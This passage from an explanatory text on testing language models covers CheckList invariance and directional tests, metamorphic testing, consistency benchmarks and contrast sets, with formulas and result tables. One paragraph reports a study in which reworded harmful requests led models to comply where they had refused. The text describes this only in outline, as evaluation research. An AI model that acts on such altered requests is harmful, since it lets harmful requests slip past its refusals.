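The vote is a doubtful check on labels. When most classifiers reject a label, either the label is wrong or the sentence is hard, and testers want hard sentences. The final vote discards only cases where all five classifiers agree with the label, so it usually keeps mislabeled sentences. Xing and colleagues point out that a synonym swap can turn "delicious food" into "acceptable food". An automatic quality classifier rated 0.7% of the machine-written sentiment cases as low quality before these additions and 31.9% afterwards.

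Other recent tools start from a written specification instead of a list of linguistic skills. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) tests the prompts that programmers build into software. A language model extracts rules from the prompt, such as "return only the part-of-speech tag", and writes inputs that might lead a model to break them. Another call to a language model checks whether the output follows the rules. This catches an answer that puts "Output:" in front of the tag, but it does not establish whether the tag is right. Testing correctness requires adding the expected answers by hand.

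*SpecEval* (2025) applies a similar method to the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave. For each statement in these documents, one language model writes test prompts and another judges whether the responses comply. People review a small subset of the test cases for validity.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human checking matters. It collects 56 safety claims from the system cards (published safety documentation) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat. An existing benchmark of harmful requests contained relevant prompts for 17 of the 29.

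Both models refused more than 95% of the benchmark's original requests. Moshood and colleagues then generated 1,836 altered versions and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the altered one. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases. Human reviewers found that in only 19 of these, about one in 16, the altered request kept the original's harmful intent and the model actually complied. Those 19 cases contradicted six of the nine claims for which refusal was the right expectation and the benchmark had a relevant prompt.

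## Invariance and directional tests

CheckList's invariance and directional expectation tests compare a model's predictions before and after an edit. Testers can therefore run them on unlabeled text, whereas most of the tests described so far need a correct label for every sentence. For sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues edited unlabeled tweets addressed to airlines.

### An idea from software testing

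A program that squares numbers should return the same result for 7,391 and −7,391. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and a tester can discover this without knowing the square of 7,391. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this kind of check in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that it suits language models because labels are expensive. A tester writes the rule once, and software can apply it to millions of inputs.

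Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form. For two inputs x and x′ and a program f:

Rᵢ(x, x′) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x), f(x′))

Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, such as "x′ is a paraphrase of x". Rₒ is the relation that should then hold between the outputs, such as "the two labels are equal". The program fails the test if Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. A failure does not show which output is wrong, and a program that makes the same mistake on both inputs often passes.

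CheckList's tests use several output relations. In the table, f is the predicted label, s is the score for positive sentiment, and a, b and c are questions that a model compares to find duplicates.

| Expectation | Formula | Example of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prediction | f(x′) = f(x) | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet |
| Monotone score | s(x′) ≤ s(x) | Add "You are lame." to a tweet |
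| Target label | f(a, b′) = "not duplicates" | Change a person's name in one question only |
| Symmetry | f(a, b) = f(b, a) | Swap the order of the two questions |
| Transitivity | if f(a, b) and f(a, c) are both "duplicates", so is f(b, c) | Pair up questions that the model has matched to a third |

CheckList counts symmetry as an invariance test and transitivity as a directional one.

### From an edit to a failure rate

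Almost any edit moves a model's probabilities slightly, so CheckList leaves some slack. A model fails an invariance test only if its prediction changes and its probability also moves by more than 0.1:

failure: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and |p(x′) − p(x)| > 0.1

Suppose that a sentiment model has two labels and calls a tweet positive if p, its probability of "positive", is at least 0.5. A tester replaces the place name in four tweets and gets these (invented) results:

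| Tweet | p before | p after | Label changes | Moves by more than 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.78 | no | no | pass |
| B | 0.54 | 0.47 | yes | no | pass |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | no | yes | pass |
| D | 0.66 | 0.31 | yes | yes | fail |

The failure rate is 1 ÷ 4 = 25%. Under the rule, tweet B does not count as a failure because the model was already nearly undecided. Tweet C does not count either, although the place name changed the probability by 0.25. The failure rate therefore understates how often the place name affects the model.

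In a directional test, the tester might add "You are lame." to five tweets. The model fails on a tweet if its score for positive sentiment rises by more than 0.1. Suppose the scores change from 0.70 to 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.05, from 0.10 to 0.10, from 0.05 to 0.12 and from 0.08 to 0.30. Only the last score rises by more than 0.1, so the failure rate is 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. An unchanged score passes, which is reasonable because the score of a tweet that already says "your service sucks" may be too low to fall further.

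### What CheckList's edits revealed

These are the failure rates that *Beyond Accuracy* reports for edits to the airline tweets, for the same five models as before:

| Edit | Expectation | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a location | unchanged | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Replace a person's name | unchanged | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
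| Add a random URL or Twitter handle | unchanged | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Swap two neighboring characters | unchanged | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Replace a neutral word ("the" with "our") | unchanged | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Add praise ("You are extraordinary.") | score does not fall | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Add an insult ("You are lame.") | score does not rise | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

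Ribeiro and colleagues chose the kinds of edit in advance and did not search for the URL or city that would fool a given model, as an adversarial attack would. The failure rates therefore measure the effect of an arbitrary edit of each kind.

Adding a random URL to a tweet changed about a quarter of Amazon's predictions, even though the URL contains no opinion. The service must be responding to something incidental, perhaps the length of the tweet or the unfamiliar string of characters. Google's results on locations suggest that its service treats some place names as mildly positive or negative in themselves. A model could learn this from training texts in which people mostly complain about one city and praise another. A typo such as "thakns" for "thanks" should not matter to a reader, but it may cause a failure by removing the only word a model was relying on.

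Google's score rose in more than a third of the cases where the edit added an insult, which is harder to explain by a single cue. The service may average over sentences, though the failure rates alone are not enough to confirm this. "You are lame" is milder than "your service sucks", so adding it could raise a very negative average.

For duplicate-question detection, the edits produced these failure rates:

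| Edit | Expectation | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the same name in both questions | unchanged | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Change a name in one question only | not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Keep one question's first word and names, and rewrite the rest | not duplicates | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Swap two neighboring characters | unchanged | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| Replace one question with a paraphrase of the other | duplicates | 69.0% | 25.0% |
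| Swap the order of the questions | unchanged | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Draw a conclusion from two earlier answers | consistent with them | 9.7% | 8.5% |

The two tests on names that expect "not duplicates" changed different parts of the question. When one question's name was switched from Donald Trump to John Green, BERT still called the pair duplicates in about a third of cases, apparently because the other words matched. When the names stayed and most of the other words changed, as in "Will the US accept Donald Trump?", it made the same mistake nearly as often. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the models anchor too strongly on names. Both results would also fit a model that is more likely to call two questions duplicates the more words they share, including names.

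Swapping the order of the questions produced the fewest failures, but these are the most clearly errors, because if question a duplicates question b, then b duplicates a, whatever the questions are about. This test doesn't require anyone to judge whether a synonym was close enough or a name was neutral.

In reading comprehension, swapping two characters in the question changed the larger BERT model's answer in 11.6% of cases. For example, changing "duty" to "udty" in a question about early steam engines changed the answer from "7 million" to "5 million". Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage changed the answer in 9.8% of cases.

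### When the edit changes the right answer

Invariance tests depend on the claim that the edit preserves the label, which is the weak point of the method. A place name is usually irrelevant to whether a tweet is a complaint, but changing "Chernobyl" to "Vienna" in "This terminal looks like Chernobyl" probably removes the complaint. Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task. "She lives in Paris" entails "She lives in France", and replacing "Paris" with "Denver" breaks the entailment. Directional tests have the same problem. "You are brilliant" at the end of a complaint about a lost suitcase reads as sarcasm, so a model may be right to lower its sentiment score.

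Cho and colleagues measured how often such cases occur. They collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers and wrote software for 36 of them. They drew 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, covering question answering, NLI, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (identifying how two people or things in a text are related). The models they tested were the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, an open model. They used simple code for some of the edits and Hermes 2 for the more complicated ones, such as paraphrases.

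The average failure rate was 18% over about 561,000 tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%. Adding a random sentence at the end led to failures in 11% of tests, and adding typing errors led to failures in 21%. The highest rate, 80%, came from a directional test in relation extraction. This test swaps two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, which should reverse the predicted relation.

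The researchers then read 937 of the failures and judged that only about 60% were real errors. The others included cases where a paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. If the same share held for all the failures, the true failure rate would be about 11% instead of 18%. The comparison of free-text answers was a second source of error. The software used a small language model to score how similar two answers were and counted them as the same if the score was above 0.8, so a correct answer in different words could count as a failure.

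Some failures were real errors. For example, GPT-4 correctly labeled a hypothesis about a man performing "neutral", because the premise left open whether he had an audience, but answered "entailment" after a paraphrase. Terragni regards a true-positive rate of around 62% as comparable to that of earlier metamorphic testing in NLP. This is good enough for a developer checking whether failures increase after an update, since the false alarms should stay roughly constant, but it is a poor basis for stating how often a model is wrong.

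### Passing by ignoring the input

A model that always answers "positive" passes every invariance test in the sentiment table. If its score never moves, it also passes the tests that add praise or insults, because a model fails those only when its score moves in the wrong direction.

Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, measured the size of this loophole. The benchmark tests small decision models, which read a text and return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, such as yes and no, or the teams that could handle a support ticket. It has 50 metamorphic relations, most of which go beyond comparing labels. One is the complement law, where q is a yes-or-no question, ¬q its negation and p the probability of "yes":

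p(q) + p(¬q) = 1

A model passes if the two probabilities sum to within 0.05 of 1, so 0.80 and 0.25 just pass. Another relation is that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone.

The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for consistency. Feng also tested a dummy model that ignores the text and gives every answer the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than any of the 21, although its accuracy was 39.8%, the same as guessing. It passed every test in which the answer should stay the same. It failed mainly where the probabilities had to change by a specific amount. For example, if two of four options are merged into one, the merged option should get a probability of one half, but the dummy gives one third to each of the three remaining options.

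Real models can come close to this behavior on individual tasks. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same examples in 4 to 15 different wordings of the instructions. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen wordings lead to the same label:

agreement = Σ n(n − 1) ÷ V(V − 1)

Agreement is Σ n(n − 1) ÷ [V(V − 1)], where V is the number of wordings, n is the number that lead to a given label, and the sum runs over all labels. If eight of ten wordings lead to "yes" and two to "no", agreement is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 64%.

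Qwen's agreement ranged from 47% to 85% across eleven datasets. One of its highest values, 85.0%, was on a dataset that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. But its F1 on that dataset, a score that combines false alarms and misses, was 11 out of 100. A model that gives the same wrong answer to nearly every question would produce numbers like these. On a story-completion dataset, Qwen had almost the same agreement (85.2%) and an F1 of 85. Hejabi and colleagues report both measures because agreement alone can't distinguish these cases. CheckList's directional tests with a target label can also detect a model that always gives the same answer, if some of the tests expect "duplicates" and others "not duplicates".

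### Decision models and negation

Feng's results show that some consistency problems remained in real models in late 2026. Most of the 21 models, which had up to 9.7 billion parameters, were unaffected by the other questions in the same request, but two were affected. One of them, Bespoke-Nimble-9B, includes all the questions in its prompt each time it answers one. When the order of the questions was reversed, its probabilities stayed within the tolerance in only 4% of tests.

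Negation was a problem for all the models. Feng negated questions with templates, one of which asks whether "yes" would be a false answer to the question. On average, the models satisfied the complement law in only 7% of these tests. In 87% of the failures, they gave "yes" a probability above one half for both the question and its negation, or below one half for both. This is undersensitivity, and it resembles what CheckList found in 2020. Such templates are clumsy, and more natural opposites raised the pass rate, but only to 42%.

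Models with similar accuracy also differed widely in consistency. Among the fourteen models that generate text one token at a time, or are built on models that do, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while consistency scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. The most accurate model overall ranked tenth for consistency. Feng did not test general-purpose chat models.

### Rewording multi-step problems

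In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on reworded versions of 19 science and mathematics problems. They paraphrased each problem, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, or presented it as an exam question or a business task. They used a small language model to compute how similar each solution was to a reference solution, and counted a result as stable if this score changed by less than 0.05.

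The least stable of the seven models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 27.0%, and the most stable was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, at 79.6%. de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that within a family of models, the larger ones are less robust. Their own figures do not bear this out:

| Family | Stable results, smaller model | Stable results, larger model | Average score change, smaller model | Average score change, larger model |
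|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (70B and 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (30B and 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% | 0.211 | 0.143 |

The larger model did worse on both measures only in the Qwen3 family. In the gpt-oss family, it did better on both. The data fit the weaker claim that size does not reliably predict stability.

Even the individual percentages are uncertain. The researchers ran each version of a problem once, and the model chose its words partly at random, so two runs of an identical problem could have differed. Similarity to a reference solution is an imperfect measure of correctness, because a right answer can be worded in many ways. The models also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off those that reason at length.

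### Adding context that should not matter

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, kept the test sentence fixed and put another sentence in front of it. The models had to fill the blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The blank refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown. The sentence in front mentioned the same two people but used a pronoun for the customer, saying that "her car" or "his car" would be ready in the morning. The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, so the probability of "she" should be the same in both cases.

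Placing a sentence with a pronoun in front changed the output of all five models: gpt-oss-20b, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They all tended to repeat that pronoun. As a control, the researchers also used unrelated sentences without pronouns. These had a smaller effect on every model except Llama, which suggests that the pronoun itself was responsible in the other four.

Without added context, four of the five models chose "she" more often for roles that people rate as more feminine. This correlation mostly disappeared when another sentence came first. A gender bias test that uses isolated sentences may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a longer text.

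Kumar and colleagues then asked whether the models were simply repeating a pronoun at some steady rate. They used a method called Contextuality-by-Default, which first allows for the overall shift in how often a model chooses each pronoun and then checks whether the answers still depend on the context. For 180 pairs of sentence templates, a dependence remained in these shares:

| Model | Template pairs with remaining dependence |
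|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% |

In 19% to 52% of pairs, a constant tendency toward repetition cannot explain the effect. These percentages are not shares of changed answers, so they should not be compared with CheckList's failure rates. The result also depends on the order of the two options in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs showed the dependence when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% did when the feminine pronoun came first.

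The study has no human comparison, which matters because the added sentence may be somewhat informative to a person choosing a pronoun. A careful writer who has just called the customer "her" might avoid "she" for the mechanic to prevent confusion. The models repeated the pronoun instead, so an effort to avoid confusion does not explain their answers. But people might also repeat pronouns to some extent, which would make the models' behavior seem less strange.

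*JevOut* measures how added context affects answers to questions with known answers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four decision systems, including the commercial model Jev, on seven datasets covering knowledge, reasoning, law and the choice of software tools. They kept only the questions that each system had answered correctly. A language model then wrote one sentence of natural-sounding background for each question. The model was not told which wrong answer the researchers were watching for. Another run of the same model checked that the sentence fitted the question and did not change the right answer.

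This single neutral sentence changed 2.2% of Jev's correct decisions to the wrong answer Jev had originally rated most likely. For the other three systems, the figure was between 6.4% and 8.4%. Xu and colleagues did not count switches to other wrong answers, so the total share of changed decisions could be higher.

The failure rate depends heavily on how the added sentence is chosen. Jev's failure rate is about 2% when this kind of harmless edit is fixed in advance. When the writing model knew which wrong answer to aim for, one sentence changed 16.9% of Jev's decisions. With up to 64 attempts per question, guided by Jev's own probabilities, the rate rose to 61.4%, and it reached 73.2% for another system. In a sample of 250 of these successful additions, a majority of three human judges found that 91.6% were natural and left the correct answer intact.

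## Contrast sets: expert edits around a test example

Contrast sets consist mostly of test examples edited so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that ignores its input can pass an invariance test, but it fails when the correct answer changes. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets as an addition to ordinary test sets. The 26 researchers took test examples from ten existing datasets, most of which team members had helped build, and rewrote the examples by hand.

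### Gaps in a dataset

Their argument can be pictured by treating every possible input to a two-label classifier as a point on a sheet of paper, red for one label and blue for the other. If the task is difficult, the line between the red and blue regions winds all over the sheet, and a model has to learn that line to classify points everywhere on the sheet. But a dataset never covers the whole sheet. Annotators reuse the same words and sentence patterns, which leaves systematic gaps, and a straight line may be enough to separate the points that remain. The test examples have the same gaps, so the straight line works on them too.

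In SNLI, for example, entailed hypotheses almost never contain the words "sleeping", "tv" or "cat". Collecting more examples in the same way would not fill this gap.

Filling every gap in the test data is not feasible, so Gardner and colleagues pick a single test example and add new examples only in the area around it. If the correct decision boundary passes through that area and the model's does not, the model will give the same answer to all the new examples and get some of them wrong. Suppose the premise describes a man surfing and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping". An editor can change the premise so that the man is napping on the beach. The correct label is then "entailment", but a model that relies on the word "sleeping" will still answer "contradiction".

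### Pivot, boundary and consistency

The original test example is the pivot, written x. The local decision boundary around it is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

local decision boundary around x = {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here y′ is the correct label of x′, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is a small number. Gardner and colleagues use "boundary" to mean the labeled points themselves, rather than the usual line between two regions, because a collection of sentences has no continuous space in which to draw a line.

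A contrast set is any sample of examples from this neighborhood, usually chosen so that y′ differs from y. In practice, experts judge whether an edited sentence is still close to the original and whether the difference matters, without calculating d.

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every example correctly, including the pivot:

contrast consistency = (number of contrast sets with f(x′) = y′ for every example) ÷ (number of contrast sets)

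Contrast consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, so it is stricter than accuracy. Suppose there are four contrast sets, each with an original test example and one edited version. A model that gets both examples right in one set and only one right in each of the other three has an accuracy of 62.5% (5 of 8) but a contrast consistency of 25% (1 of 4).

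### Writing the edits

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know best which skills the dataset should test. The builders first list the relevant phenomena, then sample test examples, called pivots, and edit each one according to the list. The edits should involve only phenomena that already occur in the test set.

DROP is a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic. Its passages describe American football games, census results and wars. The crowd workers who wrote the questions left several shortcuts in them. For example, 2 is the most frequent answer to "how many" questions, and questions about the order of events usually mention the events in the same order as the passage.

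The three annotators who edited DROP added reasoning steps to questions about wars and census results, which had fewer steps than the football questions. They reversed part of a question's meaning by changing "shortest" to "longest", or asked which countries did something instead of how many. They also changed the order of events by rearranging the question or the passage, or by swapping the dates.

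In NLVR2, a model receives two photographs and classifies a sentence about them as true or false. One true sentence describes two similarly-colored chow dogs standing face to face in similar postures. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes the sentence false. The five annotators also replaced one of the photographs with a similar image from the web, such as one with a different number of dogs.

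The parsing dataset tests an older problem in linguistics, which is deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "spaghetti", but in "We ate spaghetti with forks" it belongs to "ate". One annotator searched four collections of parsed English sentences for similar ambiguities and changed the noun phrase next to the preposition. "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", which moves the attachment from "talks" to "demanded". The annotator wrote 150 such pairs. The edit moves the attachment from a verb to a noun in half of them and from a noun to a verb in the other half.

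The editors did not check a model's answers while writing the edits. An editor who sees which sentences fool BERT will tend to write more like them, and the resulting test will measure BERT's peculiarities. Gardner and colleagues allow a trial run on a handful of edits to decide which phenomena to focus on. They also advise against automating the edits, because a program that could reliably write label-changing edits would usually have to be able to do the task already.

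Editing took one to three minutes an example for most of the datasets, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. But three annotators spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits for 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes a review. Parsing took up to 15 minutes an example because few sentences could be edited in the required way, the new phrase had to sound natural, and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis afterwards.

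### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues tested a model at or near the best published performance on each dataset. Most of these models were fine-tuned versions of pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The scores are all percentages, but they use different measures. The reading comprehension scores for DROP and Quoref, for instance, give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Dataset | Task | Edited examples | Contrast sets | Original score | Score on edits | Contrast consistency |
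|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photos true? | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Dependency parsing | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
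| DROP | Questions about numbers in a passage | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that depend on coreference | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying causes and effects to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

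Every model scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The differences between datasets are hard to interpret because the models, kinds of edit and set sizes all vary.

Sorting the edits by phenomenon shows how accuracy varies with the kind of edit. On MATRES, the model got 66.5% right when the edit changed the order of events in the sentence, and 60.0% when it changed a conjunction, such as "once" to "before". Some changes to the order of events leave the correct answer the same, which is why contrast sets are defined by edits that usually, rather than always, change the label.

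### Why the parser fails

The parser's contrast consistency of 17.3% is more informative than its accuracy. If its errors on the original and edited sentences were independent, it would get both right in 0.647 × 0.460, or about 30%, of the pairs. That calculation requires both scores to come from the same 150 pairs. The paper's appendix confirms that they do, since the 64.7% is the parser's accuracy on the pivots before the edit. (Its accuracy on all prepositions in the original data was 79%, so these ambiguous sentences were difficult for it from the start.)

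The percentages correspond to these numbers of pairs:

| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| Total | 69 | 81 | 150 |

In 114 of the 150 pairs, or 76%, the parser got exactly one sentence right. Independent errors would produce about 77 such pairs. The excess is consistent with predictions that do not respond to the edit. Each sentence has two plausible attachments, and the edit switches which one is correct, so a parser that attaches the phrase to the same word in both sentences gets exactly one right.

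Gardner and colleagues reach the same conclusion. For a sequence such as "demanded talks with", the parser seems to link "with" to the same word, either "demanded" or "talks", regardless of what follows. An ordinary test set would probably not reveal this, because it rarely contains the same three words with two different endings. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, but that figure covers every kind of link between words.

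### The range that accuracy allows

Accuracy limits how high or low consistency can be. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out the limits for contrast sets that consist of a pivot and one edit. Suppose a model gets a answers right on n pairs, which contain 2n examples. It makes 2n − a errors, and each error can spoil at most one pair. The number of fully correct pairs therefore lies in this range:

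max(0, a − n) ≤ fully correct pairs ≤ a ÷ 2

Five of the ten datasets have pairs. The table gives the range for each. Using the separate scores for original and edited examples lowers the range's upper limit to the smaller of the two scores. The last column gives what Johnson and Marasović call relative consistency.

| Dataset | Lowest possible | If errors were independent | Highest possible | Reported | Relative consistency |
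|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD English | 10.7% | 29.8% | 46.0% | 17.3% | about 0% |
| IMDb | 78.0% | 79.0% | 84.2% | 77.8% | not calculated |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| ROPES | 0% | 15.5% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 97.8% |
| MC-TACO | 0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 95.2% |

The reported consistency for IMDb is below the lowest possible value by about one review in 488. Rounding can't fully explain the difference, so either the 93.8% comes from a slightly different set of reviews or one of the three figures contains a small error. The paper confirms only for parsing that the original score comes from the pivots alone. For the other datasets, it refers to the original test set, so the limits in the table are approximate. The conclusion about IMDb is the same either way, since the model got nearly four fifths of the pairs right.

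Relative consistency compares a model with an imaginary one that has the same number of right answers scattered at random. The probability that random scattering produces exactly c fully correct pairs is

P(c | a) = (n choose c) × (n − c choose a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) ÷ (2n choose a)

The first term is the number of ways to choose the c fully correct pairs. The second is the number of ways to spread the remaining right answers over the other pairs, at most one to a pair, and the power of 2 accounts for which example in each of those pairs is correct. The divisor is the number of ways to place a right answers among 2n examples. With two pairs and two right answers there are six arrangements, and two of them put both right answers in the same pair, so P(1 | 2) = 1/3. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities for every value of c up to the model's own.

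ROPES and parsing have almost the same contrast consistency, 17.6% and 17.3%, but their relative consistencies are at opposite ends of the scale. The ROPES model gets few answers right, but they tend to fall in the same contrast sets, whereas the parser's correct answers are more numerous but tend to be spread across different sets.

A low value is better evidence than a high one. The formula assumes that all examples are equally difficult, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge. In a real dataset some passages are easier than others, so right answers tend to come in pairs even if the model has no ability to follow an edit. This could explain much of the 95% to 98% in the table. It cannot explain the parser's consistency, which is far below chance, because variation in difficulty raises consistency.

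Relative consistency also does not measure how good a model is. On 100 pairs, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency gets a relative consistency of 93%, while one with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency gets 37%, even though the second model is better on both measures.

### Are the edited examples harder?

Models might score lower because the edits made the examples harder or introduced mistakes. To check this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 pairs from each of four datasets, and nobody answered questions they had edited.

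| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Change for people | Change for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

People lost less than the model on all four datasets. On Quoref, though, their loss was nearly half the model's, so part of the model's drop there probably comes from harder or faulty examples. The test also left out DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, the three datasets with the largest drops.

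Other evidence from DROP counts against the objection. Some edits added reasoning steps, which should make a question harder. Yet in a sample of 100 edits, the model scored higher on questions with added steps (67.5) than on those with a reversed meaning (53.2) or reordered events (47.3). These last two kinds of edit mostly keep the question's length and structure but change what it asks or the facts it depends on. The sample contains only 25 to 38 edits of each kind, but the pattern points more to reliance on shortcuts than to difficulty with complexity.

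Faulty labels lower consistency more than accuracy, because one wrong label makes a correct model fail the whole set. If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect model's measured accuracy is 95%, but its consistency on sets of five examples is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Any test that requires several right answers in a row has this problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes one response, revising existing benchmarks until a reliable model should score 100%. Six of these "platinum" benchmarks cover mathematics, from single arithmetic operations to high school problems, and a model passes one only if it makes no mistakes.

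### Set size, timing and what a pass means

Even with perfect labels, consistency tends to fall as sets get larger. A model that gets 80% of examples right, with independent errors, would be consistent on 64% of pairs but only 33% of sets of five. The score therefore depends partly on how many edits the annotators wrote.

In practice, the effect of set size on consistency can be much smaller, because errors cluster. The BoolQ sets contain nearly six questions each, including the pivot. If errors were independent, RoBERTa's accuracy would give it a consistency of about 17%, but it scored 59.0%. Johnson and Marasović recommend pairs, in which one example has the feature of interest and the other lacks it. Comparing several models on the same sets also avoids the problem.

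Gardner and colleagues advise writing contrast sets before a dataset's release, when no one knows how models will fail on it. They wrote all ten of theirs months or years after release, when the weaknesses of models like BERT were well known. They concede that existing models may bias such sets, but still consider them better than an ordinary test set. Any such bias should have little effect on the conclusion about the parser, because it failed on an ambiguity that linguists and engineers had studied for decades.

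As with CheckList, a pass is weak evidence. Nobody can label every sentence near a pivot, so a model's consistency on the expert edits is only an upper bound on its consistency across all of those sentences.

In one edited film review, "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused" and "I felt quite sick by the end" became "I felt quite happy by the end". A model that only adds up positive and negative words could get both versions of the review right. Edits like these may partly explain the 77.8% consistency on IMDb. A model that passes them could still fail on the negated sentences in CheckList.

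### Contrast sets for negation

Later researchers built contrast sets into new datasets from the start. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) did this for negation. Crowd workers wrote questions about what a negation in a Wikipedia passage implies. They also edited each passage three times, once to paraphrase the negation, once to change what it applies to (its scope) and once to remove it. The dataset pairs each question with all four versions of the passage.

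The resulting 14,182 questions with answers cover more than 200 expressions of negation, including prefixes, as in "unlucky", and phrases such as "a lack of". *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) explains that models cannot solve the task when they see only the question, the type of edit or the negation word. This check resembles the hypothesis-only test that exposed flaws in SNLI.

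The best model, a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA-v2, answered the question correctly for all four versions in 42% of groups, compared with 81% for people. The human figure is a more realistic target than 100%, because even a person who answered 95% of the questions correctly, with independent errors, would get all four right in only about 81% of groups.

Combining the edits into one score hides an important difference between them. Johnson and Marasović trained two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2 on CondaQA and paired each original passage with one edit at a time:

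| Edit | Large model: accuracy | Consistency | Relative consistency | 3B model: accuracy | Consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the negation | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Change the scope | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 81% |
| Remove the negation | 67.1% | 42.4% | 10% | 76.8% | 60.7% | 89% |

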